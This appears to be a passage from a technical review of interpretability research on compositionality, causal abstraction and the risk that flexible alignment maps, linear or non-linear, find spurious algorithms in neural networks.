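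A second difficulty is that dividing a model into simple parts might produce an unmanageable number of them. To address this, Gauderis and colleagues rely on a theorem about sparse functions, which can be built from many small functions that each take only a few inputs. Every function that a computer can calculate efficiently is sparse in this sense, and the number of small functions needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The number of parts therefore does not grow exponentially, but it could still reach many millions.

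### A measure of structure with no reader

Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, also define compositionality through short descriptions, but without the term for human concepts. They start with Z, a network's activations for many inputs, and imagine the shortest program that could output them. The program first writes a short "sentence" of symbols for each input, then translates the sentences into activations, and finally corrects any errors. The compositionality of Z is

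C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z | W)

K(Z), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the whole program. K(Z | W) is the length of the translation rule and the corrections, which are the parts still needed once the set of sentences, W, is given. The score is high if the activations can express a lot and the translation is simple.

Suppose the vocabulary has 10 symbols and every sentence has four symbols. If each symbol contributes its own piece of the activations, the translation rule needs only 10 entries and an instruction to join the pieces. If the activations for each sentence are arbitrary, the rule needs an entry for each of the 10,000 sentences. Suppose also that the sentences take 8,000 bits in both cases, and the translation rule takes 1,000 bits in the first case and 16,000 in the second. The scores are 9,000/1,000 = 9 and 24,000/16,000 = 1.5.

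Elmoznino and colleagues tested this measure on artificial representations whose underlying program they knew. It gave sensible results in cases where topographic similarity did not. For example, its score rose when they built representations of the same size from longer sentences, while topographic similarity fell.

They also have a version for existing sentences, which they used to score the codes that networks invent to communicate. Codes from ordinary training scored 1, the lowest possible score, which means that the relation between message and object was entirely arbitrary. Codes scored higher when the experimenters repeatedly reset the networks and trained them on messages from the previous generation. Captions in English, French, Spanish, German and Japanese all scored about the same, though this comparison assumes that the five languages are equally expressive.

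The definition doesn't depend on human understanding. Elmoznino and colleagues stress that the sentences aren't in any human language, and that a representation can be compositional whether or not anyone knows how to compress it. Suppose a tidy network has separate units for colour and shape, and a scrambled copy has units for their sums and differences. The copy would get nearly the same score, since a program needs only a few extra bits to undo the scrambling, but a person looking at the units would notice a much bigger difference.

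The theory is more relevant to generalisation than to interpretability. Elmoznino and colleagues argue that a simple translation rule which fits the data should also work for new sentences, but they leave experiments on how the score, C(Z), relates to compositional generalisation for later. Nobody can compute C(Z) exactly, because that would mean searching every possible program. They sketch a way to estimate it, but haven't applied it to the case that matters most here, a trained network whose sentences are unknown.

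### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Researchers often start with an algorithm that people already understand and ask whether a network carries it out. The usual framework for this is causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) presents as a theoretical foundation for interpretability. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing whatever corresponds to it in the network.

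Take the task from the example of the child with shapes and faces, judging whether two pairs are alike. A possible algorithm compares the left pair, compares the right pair, and then compares the results. A test of this algorithm goes as follows:

1. Give the network "cat, cat, dog, dog". Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Give it "cat, pig, dog, dog", where the left pair doesn't match, and record the activations.
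3. Run the first input again, but replace whatever stands for "the left pair matches" with its value from the second input.
4. See whether the answer changes to no, as the algorithm predicts.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that turn out as predicted. Because it is hard to know what to replace, researchers train an alignment map that converts the activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back. The standard method allows only maps that rotate or reflect the activations.

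The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a perfect map always exists without such a limit rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
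- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second assumption means the activations always identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do and, by the third assumption, select activations that produce that answer.

The first four assumptions seem mild. The paper shows that transformers with random weights almost always meet the second, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output in practice.

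The experiments go beyond the theorem because they include networks that couldn't do the task. On the pairs task, rotations matched the algorithm well in the early layers of a small trained network but much less well in the third layer. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer, which removed the difference that had seemed to show where the computation happens. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

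The other task was to complete a sentence with the right name, as in the example with Mary, John and the book. The algorithm keeps track of the order of the names. Only the two larger of the four Pythia models learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the algorithm to all four. The match was perfect when the models had random weights. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to improve at the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly along with the model's.

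This last result makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but the paper states that it has no formal argument for preferring them. Linear maps will miss anything a network encodes non-linearly, but researchers who allow any map will find whatever they look for.

### Replies

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the theorem to an old problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a naive account of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any program, because one can always find some mapping between the two. The new theorem is stronger because it applies even to an account that requires the right causes and effects.

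The problem shows up in a small circuit that checks whether two pairs of inputs both match or both differ. The circuit compares the left pair in one step, and in a separate step gets the final answer directly from all four inputs, perhaps from a table. It never compares the right pair. But an analyst can define a new variable that is true when the circuit's two results agree, which happens exactly when the right pair matches. With suitably complicated interventions, the circuit then counts as carrying out the algorithm that compares both pairs.

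Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that the circuit implements the algorithm on their minimal definition, because the mapping lets someone control the circuit in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, since a contrived mapping gives no reason to expect correct predictions about new inputs. For example, if the circuit had to judge arrows instead of faces, nothing in it would carry a comparison of the right pair over to the new case.

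The experiments partly support this reply. The non-linear map's accuracy fell to a low level when the test sentences contained names that weren't in its training data, so accurate maps had learned something about particular names as well as their order. But the maps worked on new test items similar to those in training, so an ordinary held-out test wouldn't have revealed this reliance on names.

In their reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard also overstate how hard it was to find the contrived maps. They describe the search as strikingly difficult, but that is true only of one algorithm on the pairs task. That algorithm merely copies the first object, and no map matched it at better than about 50%. The maps for the more natural algorithms were much easier to train.

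Causal abstraction needs a candidate algorithm in advance. Gauderis and colleagues respond by proposing to look first for a simple decomposition of the network, and then for an algorithm in it. They allow complicated mappings, but count a mapping's length against the explanation. This is sensible, but it relies on measuring the effort of interpretation, which nobody can yet do.

### Linear maps can mislead too

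*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that allowing only linear maps doesn't entirely remove the problem. Its example is a rule that no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one.

Imagine a network with two activations. The first, g, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and has no effect on the verb. The second, n, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive, and it is −1 for both phrases. An analyst chooses the coordinates

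a = g and b = n − 2g

so that converting back gives n = b + 2a. For "the man", a is −1 and b is 1. Now the analyst replaces a with its value for "the woman", which is 1. Converting back gives n = 1 + 2 = 3, and the verb becomes plural. It looks as though gender controls the verb, but the link between them exists only in the analyst's coordinates.

Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that suitable linear maps exist whenever one direction in the activations separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough. They found such a map for the gender rule in Pythia 1B, using a rotation followed by a linear step on two coordinates.

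A more worrying case involves a rule that a researcher might well propose, that Llama 3.1 8B carries a one when adding 27 and 64, as a person does. If the model has an internal variable for the carry, then replacing its value with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found a map that did this reliably. But when they removed the two directions it used, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. The model's addition hardly seems to depend on those directions, although other components may have made up for the loss.

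They conclude that high intervention accuracy is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient.

### Saying that a network contains rules

A claim that a network contains a given set of rules is therefore incomplete unless researchers state which mappings they allowed. With no restriction, every network that meets the five assumptions contains every set of rules that gives the right answers, so we learn nothing about any particular network from the claim. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

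A claim to have identified a network's algorithm with a trained map is more informative if it passes several checks. The same kind of map should fail on a network with random weights and on one that can't do the task. The map should work on parts it wasn't trained on, such as new names. Removing the structure identified with the map should harm the network's ordinary performance, unless the network has a backup. Rival algorithms should fit less well. The evidence is also better without a trained map, because a map could itself supply the connection between the network and the algorithm. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, for example, used no map when they swapped two positions inside an attention head and correctly predicted where a later head would attend.

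The same point affects the older debate about symbols. If any mapping counts, a network that gives the right answers implements a Classical system almost automatically, so Fodor and McLaughlin's charge that it merely implements one is not a meaningful criticism. They did restrict the mapping, by requiring each part to be present whenever the whole is. Without some such restriction, the two sides would have had nothing to disagree about.
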